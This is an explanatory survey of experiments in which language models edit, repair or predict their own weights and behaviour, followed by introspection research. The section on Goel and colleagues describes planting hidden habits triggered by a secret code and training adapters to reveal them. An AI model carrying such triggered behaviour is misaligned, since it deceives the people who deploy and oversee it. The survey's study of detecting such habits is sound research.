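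The model judges its edits by paired tests, in which the original and edited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For each problem, the software takes the share of right answers with the edit and subtracts the share without it. The average of these differences, D, is the estimated gain. If dᵢ is the difference for problem i and there are m problems, the standard error is

√[ sum of (dᵢ − D)² / (m × (m − 1)) ]

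If the differences on four problems are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, the estimated gain is 25 percentage points with a standard error of 14, so the model would need more problems to get a reliable estimate.

Fan and colleagues used two protocols. In the first, the model alone decides whether to submit its edit. In the second, the software tests the edit once on 256 practice problems that the model can't otherwise use, and the model then submits or withdraws it. The second protocol also lets the model compare up to four edits in one request.

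### Weakening a direction

The model's tools include a ready-made function for one kind of edit:

new W = W − αuuᵀW

Here W is a matrix through which a layer writes its output, u is a unit vector, and α sets the strength of the edit. This is the edit Astra made to Qwen's columns, applied to a whole matrix at once. For a 2 × 2 example, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and let W have the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3). The first column points along u and the second is perpendicular to it, so uᵀW = (5, 0), and uuᵀW has the columns (3, 4) and (0, 0).

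| Strength | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| no edit | (3, 4) | (4, −3) |
| α = 0.05 | (2.85, 3.8) | (4, −3) |
| α = 1 | (0, 0) | (4, −3) |
| α = 5 | (−12, −16) | (4, −3) |

As with Astra's edit, an α above 1 reverses the part of the layer's output along u, while a small α only weakens it. The part at right angles to u stays the same.

### What the 27B model changed in itself

Under the first protocol, the model had two sessions. In one, answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long, which made every test slow. The model found that its hidden states in a looping answer repeated every 32 tokens, and it weakened the presumed direction of the loop in ten matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems the model had picked, but not on a broader set of thirty, so the model withdrew it.

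In the other session, which had a limit of 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of the practice answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were right. The model compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and first edited the late layers, where they differed most. When its tests showed that most of these edits did harm, it moved to layer 8. It computed a direction from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and edited that layer's two output matrices with an α of 0.05.

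Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6% on the 39 practice problems the model used to test this edit. On 490 new problems, each answered eight times under the longer token limit, it rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%. The model got 289 answers right only with the edit and 247 only without it. If the edit had no effect, a gain this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

The second protocol produced larger gains. In the first eight sessions, the model withdrew five times. Three of those sessions ended without any edit that had passed the model's own tests, and in two the model gave up its edit after a gain of only 0.2 points on the reserved problems. It submitted the other three edits:

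| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | – | 57.2% |
| 1 | time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | α = 5 in the last layer, along a direction the model measured | 6.6 points | 61.3% |
| 8 | time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 63.8% |

The edits from sessions 2 and 8 clearly helped, but the one from session 1 may have had no effect. The check on reserved problems could not distinguish the session 1 edit from the session 8 edit, because its standard error was 1.2 points and it used the shorter token limit.

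The edit from session 8 is remarkably simple. Of the model's 64 layers, 48 keep a fast-weight memory descended from DeltaNet's, which fades a little with every token. The share that the memory retains is

e^(−A × ln(1 + e^(z + b)))

where A is a fixed positive number, z depends on the current token, and b is the time-step bias. Suppose A = 0.1 and z + b = 0. The memory then retains 93.3% at each token, and 25% after 20 tokens. Raising b by 0.5 lowers these figures to 90.7% and 14%. The model reasoned that faster fading would help its long chains of thought get stuck less often.

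In Fan and colleagues' experiment, every session starts from the original weights, so the edit from session 8 doesn't build on the earlier ones. They plot the accuracy of the latest submitted edit, which rises from session to session, and write that the model "keeps getting better". But three independent edits would rise in accuracy by chance one time in six, and the same three sessions in reverse order would have produced a fall from 63.8% to 57.8%.

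### How much of the gain comes from finishing?

Fan and colleagues count an answer as wrong if the model is still thinking when it reaches the token limit. Without an edit, 33.6% of answers to the new problems reached the limit. This fell to 28.8% with the edit from session 2 and to 26.1% with the edit from session 8.

Almost the entire gain came from the model finishing more of its answers. The original model finished 66.4% of its answers and got 57.2% right, so about 86% of its finished answers were right. With the edit from session 2, it finished 71.2% and got 61.3% right, and with the edit from session 8, it finished 73.9% and got 63.8% right. In both cases, the share of finished answers that were right stayed at about 86%.

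A constant ratio could hide some improvement in reasoning if the newly finished problems were harder than the rest, but some of them were easy. Under the first protocol, Fan and colleagues found answers in which the original model reached the right result early, then used up its remaining tokens repeating that it was about to write the result down.

Finishing more often within the same token limit benefits anyone who uses the model. To test whether the edits do anything else, researchers could give the original model a much larger limit. If the gap between the original and edited models closed, the edits would mainly save tokens. Researchers could also test the original model with thinking switched off, since that alone recovered most of what Astra's edit gained for the 0.8-billion-weight Qwen. Syed, who measured this, recommends reporting the result with thinking off alongside results at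 several token limits and for edits at random positions.

Other baselines would show how much the model's reasoning contributed. The edit from session 8 adds 0.5 to every weight of one kind, so a short script could try several such shifts without any reasoning. Another useful baseline would be ordinary training on the same practice problems. Skianis and Likas made that comparison for edits to other models and concluded that writing weights by reasoning added legibility but not accuracy. Fan and colleagues report results for these self-edits only in mathematics, so nobody knows whether a faster-fading memory harms tasks that depend on details from much earlier in a text.

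### Smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the same task and tools to three smaller models from the same family.

| Model | Code runs that failed | Paired tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 90% | 0 | no edit |
| 4B | 12% | 17 | withdrew its edits |
| 9B | 37% | 18 | accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0% |
| 27B, 16,384 tokens | 25% | 5 | withdrew its edit |
| 27B, 4,096 tokens | 12% | 15 | accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3% |

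The 2B model wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights" and never ran itself. The 4B model added random noise to its weights. The edited copy solved nothing in any of its paired tests, but the model kept adding edits until it had changed 240 matrices and vectors, and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model tested its edits mainly on problems that it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't show that it was losing the ability to solve the others. It submitted an edit that turned its answers into garbled text.

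The smaller models could write edits, but they didn't use the evidence from their tests. Fan and colleagues conclude that self-rewriting emerges with scale. The 27B model did behave very differently, but it was also tested under more favourable conditions. At the token limit that all four sizes shared, it didn't improve itself either. Its successes came from a session with a shorter limit, which allowed more tests, and from the second protocol, which provided a final check and more attempts. The smaller models weren't tested in either setting, and each had only one complete session on its own weights.

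### Repairing a damaged copy

When a self-edit fails, either the model couldn't find the right change or no such change exists. Fan and colleagues made sure that one existed by causing the fault themselves. In layer 30 of a copy of the 27B model, they replaced eight rows of one output matrix with random numbers that had 200 times the spread of the matrix's normal values. The damaged copy solved none of 200 new problems, while the undamaged model solved 58.5%. They told the model only that some values in the copy were corrupt.

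The model first suspected the earliest layers, and its edits there failed. It then computed a simple ratio for each of many output matrices:

largest weight / median weight (both ignoring signs)

The damaged matrix had a ratio of 1,397, and no other had more than 162.3. The model identified this matrix but also diagnosed widespread damage. Its repair capped every weight in that matrix and 19 others at 15 times the median.

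| Version of the copy | Accuracy on 200 new problems |
|---|---|
| damaged | 0% |
| all 20 matrices capped | 33.0% |
| only the damaged matrix capped | 55.0% |
| only the other 19 capped | 0.5% |
| undamaged model | 58.5% |

The model therefore diagnosed the damage better than it repaired it. Capping the damaged matrix alone would have almost fully restored the copy, but the 19 unnecessary changes lowered its score by 22 points.

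The repair shrank the damaged weights but didn't recover their original values. The largest weight in the damaged rows was 0.071 before the damage, 10.1 after it and 0.108 after the cap. The numbers in those rows were still random, but they were now too small to dominate everything else. The repair also improved accuracy on image tasks, although the model had tested it only on text. Across six sets of these tasks, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

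None of the smaller models repaired its copy. The 9B model's code printed a spread for the damaged matrix that was about eight times that of any other matrix, but the model did not respond to this result.

This fault was easy to find once the model looked at the right statistic. In an earlier trial, noise 60 times the normal spread had barely affected accuracy, so Fan and colleagues had to use noise strong enough to stand out clearly. A script that looked for the highest ratio would also have found the fault, although the model had to think of the ratio itself. Damage that breaks a network without creating unusual values, such as reversing the signs of some weights or shuffling rows, would be a harder test.

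### In what sense does the model edit itself?

Ren and colleagues define self-improvement in their survey as an update that a system itself causes in its parameters or in the software around it. The experiment fits this definition because the 27B model chose the edits, wrote the code and decided what to keep. But several features of the experiment make it less self-referential than its name suggests.

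The model edits a copy of itself and every session starts afresh, so no edit has influenced how it makes later edits. In the repair task, the undamaged model fixed a damaged copy, which could not have fixed itself because it couldn't solve a single problem.

Fan and colleagues also supplied part of the method. They gave the model the function for removing a direction and advised it to study its unfinished answers, find the components responsible, and try changes at several strengths. The model still had to choose the direction, the layers and the strength. The best edit changed the time-step biases and didn't use the function.

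The tools also don't require the editor and the edited network to be the same model. The model learned about its weights by measuring them, as it would have with another network's weights. To test whether being the same model helps, Fan and colleagues could have a different model of similar ability edit the 27B model with the same tools and number of sessions.

### A model that keeps its edits

In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the edits also change the model that proposes them. That model is Qwen3.5-0.8B, the one with the looping problem. It picks one or two matrices or vectors from a catalogue of 318, reads some statistics and sample values, and proposes a simple change, such as adding a number to a block of weights. Software then tests the edited model on two batches of practice problems. If the edited model gets enough additional answers right and does no worse on either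 batch, it takes over both solving problems and proposing the next edit.

The best runs raised accuracy from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. One edit that changed only 16 numbers raised the MATH-500 score to 24.2%. This model is smaller than the 2B model that couldn't edit itself at all in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Here, software guaranteed the format of every edit and decided which ones to keep, so the model size at which self-editing starts to work depends heavily on the set-up.

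The 0.8B model showed little understanding of what it was doing. Software rejected 69% of its 11,580 proposals, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or broke an explicit rule. The first layer received 62% of the valid edits when the catalogue listed the layers in order, but 2.9% when the order was random. The model's full explanation for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11." Its edits often contained a number copied from what it had just read.

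Ling and colleagues also ran several of the controls that are missing for the 27B model:

- They replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. On GSM8K its best result was 32.8%, compared with 31.9% for the model under the same conditions. On MATH-500 the model did better, reaching 17.3%, while random search found no improvement with the same number of attempts and reached 13.6% with about 70% more.
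- They kept the editor at its original weights and let only the problem-solver change. On GSM8K this worked about as well on average, so changing the editor brought no clear benefit.
- They chose some runs in advance and tested them whatever happened. With the ordered catalogue, these gained 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500 on average, about half as much as the best runs.

Ling and colleagues didn't try random search with the ordered catalogue, which produced the strongest results. They explain that such crude edits can work because anything that disrupts the original model's loops can help. Almost every answer that an edit corrected was one the original model had not finished.

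The direction of the best edits supports this explanation. The three highest GSM8K scores came from models with a lower decay rate in the first layer, which makes memory fade more slowly, but the best edit of the 27B model made memory fade faster. The models and layers differ, but if opposite changes can both reduce the number of unfinished answers, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model understood the fault. The 27B model loses far fewer answers to the token limit than the 0.8B model, so random edits might help it less, but nobody has tested this.

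### When the model writes the lesson

In other systems, a language model chooses how it will be trained, and gradient descent updates the weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, SEAL. Given a passage to learn, the model writes a list of statements that follow from it and is then trained on them. For puzzles, the model instead chooses the training settings and ways to vary the examples, such as rotating or reflecting them. Zweiger and colleagues call the model's text a self-edit, although it contains no weights.

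SEAL also learns to write better self-edits:

1. The model writes several self-edits for the same passage or puzzle.
2. Gradient descent applies each one to a separate copy of the model.
3. Software tests each updated copy.
4. The model trains on the self-edits that led to the best results, so that it writes more like them.

In the main test, the model answered questions about passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with the passages hidden. It answered 33.5% correctly after training directly on the passages and 47.0% after training on SEAL's own statements. Training on statements written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave a lower score than training on SEAL's.

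On puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, 72.5% of SEAL's self-edits led to a right answer, compared with 20% before it had learned to write them. Without any weight changes, the model solved none of the puzzles. The experiment covered only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5% is 29 out of 40, and Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with well-chosen training.

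A SEAL model takes the passage or puzzle as input, but not its current weights. It doesn't need to identify which weights store a fact, because gradient descent determines which weights to change. This makes SEAL better suited to adding knowledge than the direct edits described above, which mostly removed an obstacle. But the model controls only the training data and a few settings.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) gives the model slightly more control by letting Qwen3-8B also write the instructions for producing its self-edits. Without a record of earlier attempts, its instructions worked about as well as the weaker of two human-written ones. Adding a record improved the results, but they didn't surpass those from the stronger one. The rule for turning self-edits into weight changes stayed fixed. Pari's more ambitious goal, described in the blog post *Towards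 Self-Editing Models*, is a model that would keep editing itself like a Python script that changes its own source file, without relying only on an external optimiser.

### Networks that turn text into weights

A hypernetwork can replace the training step by reading a text and outputting weight changes for a language model in a single forward pass. Changing every weight separately would require an enormous output, so the hypernetwork produces a LoRA adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a full change would take a million numbers, while an adapter made of a 1,000 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 1,000 matrix takes 16,000.

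Even so, the output is large, and *SHINE* (2026) lists this as one of the main difficulties, along with turning the meaning of a text into precise numbers. Text-to-LoRA, a 2025 system that *LatentSkill* (2026) describes, handles the size much as coordinate addressing does. Its hypernetwork receives a description of the task and a code for one place in the language model, and outputs the adapter for that place, but it doesn't explicitly account for how the layers work together. The system in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the adapters for all layers jointly.

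*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to store documents in a language model's weights. An existing method, context distillation, trains the model to answer without a document as it would have answered with it, but this normally takes a separate round of training for every document. The Doc-to-LoRA hypernetwork learns to predict the result of that training, so it can produce an adapter after reading a new document once. With the adapter, the language model retrieved single facts hidden in long texts almost perfectly, even when the text was up to four times longer than the model could normally read.

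Here the language model has even less control over the change than in SEAL, because a separate network determines it. In SHINE, the language model still contributes by reading the text first, and its hidden states become the hypernetwork's input. A model could also write the text that the hypernetwork converts. Without a training run, it would then be able to choose what it learns.

The largest system so far is the *Internalizer* (2026), which writes adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, twenty times larger than any earlier target for this method. After the Internalizer had read a new document of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly without having the document in its context. Without the adapter, the model could already predict about 63% of the tokens from the words before them.

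The test supplied the correct preceding text at every step. At the same accuracy, a model reciting a 1,000-token document from memory would make about 150 mistakes and have to continue from each one. The developers describe the result as a starting point and plan to train the hypernetwork on real tasks next.

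## Does access to its own weights give a system self-knowledge?

When Fan and colleagues had their 27-billion-weight model repair a damaged copy of itself, the model could read every weight in the copy, but it first looked for the fault in the wrong layers. Access alone didn't tell it what was wrong. Yet there is a simple argument that access to its own weights should give a system self-knowledge:

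1. A network's weights, together with its architecture, fix its behaviour.
2. A system that can read its own weights therefore has all the information about its behaviour.
3. So the system can know how it will behave.

The first step is sound, and Atkinson starts from the same premise. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, but the weights still fix the probabilities. The second step also holds, if "having the information" means only that the facts follow from the weights. The third step fails because a system may have access to its weights but be unable to work out what follows from them.

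*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a short Python function as an illustration. The function scrambles its input with SHA-256, a standard method designed to be infeasible to reverse. It returns "yes" if the result equals a certain long number and "no" otherwise. Someone reading the code can easily see the two possible outputs but can't tell which input produces "yes".

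A system could find out how it responds to a particular input by running a copy of its weights on that input, but any other system with the same file could do that too. To learn something more general from the weights, such as whether the network flatters its users, a system needs a way to interpret them. GPT-6 Astra lacked a reliable way to do this when it failed to pick out the sycophantic version of Gemma from weights alone.

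iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* describes why it would be hard to train a "weight oracle", a model that answers questions about any network from its weights. The weights wouldn't fit into its context window. Even if each token carried 4,096 weights, Llama-3.1-8B could take in only 6.7% of a model its own size. Different models probably also represent the same concept in different ways, and nobody has a large collection of fully understood models to train the oracle on.

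Atkinson's experiment avoided these problems by using small networks whose purpose was known. He retrained part of an image classifier 60,000 times, each time to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object. A second network then read the 400,000 retrained weights and named the right kind 71.3% of the time. But when the classifiers recognised two kinds of object, the second network's top two guesses were both right only 1.4% of the time. Atkinson also shuffled the classifiers' units without moving their connections to match, which should have scrambled their behaviour. The second network still did much better than chance, so it had partly learned to recognise statistical traces of training rather than what the classifier would do.

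### Does a quine know itself?

Chang and Lipson wrote that self-replication "involves a degree of introspection and self-awareness". Their quine stores a description of itself, but even a perfect quine may be unable to predict anything about its own behaviour.

The two-weight quine with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1 copies both of its weights exactly. Those weights also determine that it would output 1.5 for an input of 3, but the network cannot predict this before it receives the 3.

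The same is true of the network that Chang and Lipson also trained to classify digits. A perfect version would output all 21,100 of its weights, but it could not answer questions about how it classifies, such as which digits it tends to confuse. Chang and Lipson did not test whether it could predict its own mistakes.

Lipson's later work on robots uses a more demanding idea. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu, Lipson and colleagues, 2022) defines self-modelling as the process by which a system learns "a predictive model of its own dynamics". By this definition, a quine has no self-model, even though it has a copy of itself. A robot with a self-model can simulate movements before it makes them. The advantage over learning without a self-model grew with the number of ways the robot could move (R² = 0.90).

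### Can a model predict itself without reading its weights?

A network uses its weights to compute every answer it gives, so it might use them to predict what it would do, even if it never receives their values as input.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this with questions about hypothetical answers. For example, a model might have to give the second character of the word it would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The experiment had three steps:

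1. Train a first model on about 30,000 questions of this kind, with its own behaviour as the right answers.
2. Train a second model on the same facts about the first.
3. Ask both to predict the first model's behaviour on new kinds of prompts.

If the first model had only learned patterns from the examples, the second should have done about as well. It did much worse:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
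|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

More examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

Binder and colleagues then changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about hypothetical answers. On new prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions partly reflected its updated weights, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

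Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, first working out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then finding the second letter. This would explain why models failed to predict features of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since a model can't compose a whole story internally before it writes its first word. Models also didn't always predict their own behavior better than other models did. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether pressure from a user would sway its answers, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

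Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no evidence that 21 open models without special training had special access to themselves. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to two sentences with its answer when asked which sentence was better. If a model has special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a nearly identical model's probabilities. Some of the models tested differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

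A model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than the similarity between models would predict. Even within a single model, the correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result, even for random strings of words, which had no right answer for models to agree on.

The two studies are compatible, because the models in *Looking Inward* also predicted themselves poorly before training. GPT-4o scored 32.6%, roughly what it would have got by always giving the most common answer. But Song and colleagues point to a weakness in the earlier comparison. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama may have done better partly because it was similar to the model it was predicting. A fairer comparison would use a model nearly identical to Llama, trained on the same facts. If that model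 did equally well, the advantage would come from similarity and not from access to one particular set of weights.

Song and colleagues acknowledged that larger, closed models might give a different result. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (how they respond to prompts), and that this ability appears without explicit training. But it does not carry over easily from one model or task to another, so success on one kind of question is weak evidence of success on others.

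### Can a model report what is happening inside it?

A model can predict an answer without noticing anything about its internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model notices changes to its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when the prompt asked about that word and subtracted the average for other words. This gave a direction that represents the concept. Lindsey then added this direction to the model's activations while asking whether the model detected an "injected thought".

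An answer counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept and noticed the injection before writing the word. Without the last condition, a model could succeed by inferring the injection from its own output. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions.

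The model may also use its earlier activations without being asked to introspect. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into one of its replies. When later asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the word's concept into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

The prompt may partly account for the model's reports of injected concepts. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tells the model in the prompt that half the trials contain an injection. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the injected concept. Lindsey also warns that the model may invent the details it adds, such as how a thought "feels".

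Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, that dependence must not run through the model's own output, and the model must represent that it is in that state. The experiments don't directly demonstrate the last requirement, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel question it most in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They compare it to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Self-simulation of the kind Binder and colleagues propose would need only the ordinary program's ability to use values.

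A very simple rule could pass the injection test. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations get unusually large would often be right, but its only description of its own state would be whether those activations exceeded a threshold.

To see whether models detect injections or just anything odd, Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations untouched but included a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed a version of the original test, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama scored near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, which may behave differently.

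Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text matched or outperformed the models, so the models didn't need access to their activations.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how much the information in a model can differ from what it can report. A model reads nine numbered sentences while the researchers alter its activations on one of them, and is then asked to identify that sentence. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

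| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| random weights | 37.2% | – |
| after 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, a simple classifier could read the answer from the model's activations almost perfectly, but the model itself did no better than chance. The classifier had an advantage, because it learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none. Still, the model failed to use information that was present in its own activations. A system with access to its own weights could fail in the same way, which undermines the argument that access gives self-knowledge.

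The result also makes the later success less impressive. The altered sentence leaves traces even in a network with random weights, so a model can learn to identify that sentence without any broad ability to inspect itself. The success was also fragile, as the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues altered the activations at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

### Can training turn weights into descriptions?

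Goel and colleagues tried to teach models to describe changes to their own weights. They made 4,760 small sets of weight changes, each giving a model a hidden habit. One made the model bring up American basketball only if the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained a LoRA adapter on 4,660 of the changed models. With the adapter attached, each model had to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

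On the 100 remaining models, answers from Qwen3-4B with the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the right topic. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses based on the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when an invisible character replaced the secret code, so it hadn't just learned to handle one kind of trigger.

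A second adapter learned to recover the headline behind a set of news stories that a model had trained on. Each adapter worked well for its own kind of change and hardly at all for the other:

| Adapter on Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| none | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic. The adapters got none of the 100 test codes right with any of five models. This may be because, as with the Python function, it is easier to see what a program can output than to find the input that triggers a particular output. Goel and colleagues present this explanation as partly speculative.

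These models don't read their weights as data either. The adapter runs together with the changed weights, and Goel and colleagues don't know whether it responds to the weights themselves or to their effect on the activations. Activation oracles, which iter.ca also describes, are language models that take another model's activations as input, in place of an ordinary token, and are trained to answer questions about them.

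### What happens when a network learns to predict itself?

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, made self-prediction part of ordinary training. Their networks classified images or film reviews and also had to predict some of their own activations. The total loss was

w_c × classification loss + w_s × average of (predicted activation − actual activation)²

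where w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. Unlike in Chang and Lipson's training, gradient descent could change the targets as well as the predictions. If an activation is 2 and the prediction is 1.5, the network can reduce the error by raising the prediction or by lowering the activation. It can learn about itself, or it can become easier to predict.

The networks with self-prediction were simpler than those without it. On handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews, their last-layer weights had a narrower spread. Their real log canonical threshold, a measure of how many parameters a network effectively uses, was also lower. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or dropped slightly, but rose a little on the film reviews. When self-prediction counted for too much in training, the smallest networks trained on digits failed to learn them.

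A simpler network doesn't necessarily know more about itself. In the digit networks, the layer that predicted the activations also received them as input, so it could have passed them through unchanged. It would then have needed no knowledge of how the activations arose, like the networks that copy a weight they have just received. A network can also make prediction easy by shrinking its activations and always predicting values near zero, much like the zero quine. Comparing these networks with others trained only to keep their activations small would show how much the prediction itself contributes.

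A follow-up, *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), looked for a benefit beyond simplicity and found that agents trained to predict their own attention (which information they were prioritising) also got better at predicting other agents' attention. This suggests that what a network learns by modelling itself can be useful for other tasks, and that such knowledge isn't specific to its own weights.

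In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), Tomaszewski had a network learn about its own parts by disabling them. Testing parts one at a time can mislead, because if two parts do the same job, an effect appears only when both are removed. The system therefore tried some removals in pairs, recorded the effects and trained a self-model to predict the effects of removals it hadn't tried.

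The average error of these predictions fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 as the number of tested pairs rose from 4 to 56. In a separate test, Tomaszewski shuffled the records so that effects were matched with the wrong removals, and the error rose from 0.0138 to 0.0740. So the self-model had learned what particular parts do, not just how large the effects usually are.

Using its self-model to choose how to reorganise itself helped the system somewhat. Its choices fell short of the best one by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.38 for random choices. But it did not do significantly better than a system that only stored its test results, and it did not reliably identify which parts work better together than separately. The system experimented on itself, but its self-model learned from a record of removals and their effects that an outside observer could have used just as well.

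### Which kinds of self-model has anyone shown?

The word "self-knowledge" covers at least four abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

| Ability | Best evidence | Main limit | Does the system read its weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| copying its weights | Norton's hand-built network, exactly; Chang and Lipson's trained quine, roughly | predicts nothing about behaviour | only Norton's, from a description on a tape |
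| predicting its behaviour | Binder and colleagues; for hidden habits, Goel and colleagues | short answers, or one kind of habit at a time | no |
| reporting its internal states | Lindsey; for the location of a change, Rubin and colleagues | may detect only that something is odd | no |
| diagnosing causes | the 27-billion-weight model's repair; Tomaszewski | needs experiments, and misses some causes | only the 27-billion-weight model |

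Premakumar and colleagues' networks don't fit neatly into any row. They predicted their own activations, but to do this they may have needed to do little more than copy those activations to their output or keep them small.

The best evidence that a model can predict its behaviour or report its internal states comes from models that run on their weights but never read them. Reading weights helped most with diagnosis, where the 27-billion-weight model could compare one matrix with another and then test a repair on a copy. It still needed a method for interpreting the numbers and a way to run the copy.

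## How much of itself can a self-modifying network change?

The 27-billion-weight model in Fan and colleagues' experiment could rewrite nearly every weight in a copy of itself, but it could not change how the layers were connected, which score it had to raise, or the software that tested its edits. Every self-modifying system described so far has parts it cannot change, though these differ between systems.

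| | 1993 design | SRWM | Hope | Evolving hypernetworks | Self-rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | any weight, including those that control the changes | every weight in the matrix | fast memories often, slower layers rarely | offspring's weights, including those that set mutation rates | most weights in a copy |
| Architecture | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Form of an update | fixed: add an amount to an addressed weight | fixed: delta rule | fixed: learn a self-produced target | fixed: random change of limited size | free: any code without gradients |
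| Objective | low error on training sequences | low error or high game score | predict text | high score in a game or simulation | more right answers in maths |
| Outer loop | gradient descent on starting weights | gradient descent on starting weights | pre-training | copying and selection | sessions run by software |
| Evaluation | supplied answers | supplied answers or rewards | the next token of the text | task score | the model's own tests, then one check by software |
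| After a reset | changes are lost | changes are lost | slower layers are meant to keep more | surviving offspring keep them | the edit stays on file, but the next session starts from the original |

The architecture and the objective stay fixed in all five. The fixed architecture is a design choice, because a network that modifies itself without gradients could also add or remove units, as Kirsch and Schmidhuber point out. Dataflow matrix machines already allow this.

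There is also a trade-off between using a change and keeping it. The 1993 design and the SRWM use their changes immediately but lose them when they are reset. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, an edit can last indefinitely, but the model that wrote it never runs with that edit applied.

### Learning to learn to learn

Irie and colleagues write that a self-referential network can in principle improve itself recursively, by learning to learn, learning to do that better, and so on. Each update also changes the weights that produced it, so the process does not have to stop at a top level.

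A self-modifying network can have endlessly many levels of learning and still be confined to what its update rule allows. A rough analogy is a number that grows by 10% at every step (1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.331). Its increases (0.1, 0.11, 0.121) also grow by 10%, as do the increases in those increases, and so on without end, yet one unchanging rule produces every level.

The main objection is that the network's useful changes depend on its initial training. An SRWM's starting matrix and its inputs determine every later change, and gradient descent adjusted that matrix so that those changes would lower the error on training sequences. If those sequences were 100 steps long, training did not favour changes that only help after 10,000 steps. The network could still make such a change, but only by luck or because what it learned on short sequences carries over to longer ones.

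The experiments don't establish how many levels an SRWM uses, because DeltaNet, which can't change how it adapts, performed almost as well when the images changed partway through a sequence. In Behrouz and colleagues' account of nested learning, designers add the levels, and pre-training is the outermost one.

### Removing the outer loop

Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to do without gradient descent on the starting weights. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, works as follows:

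1. Start a pool with one network whose weights are random.
2. Pick a network from the pool, favouring those with a higher average reward.
3. Run it on the task for 1,000 steps, during which it changes its own weights.
4. Add the changed network to the pool and return to step 2.

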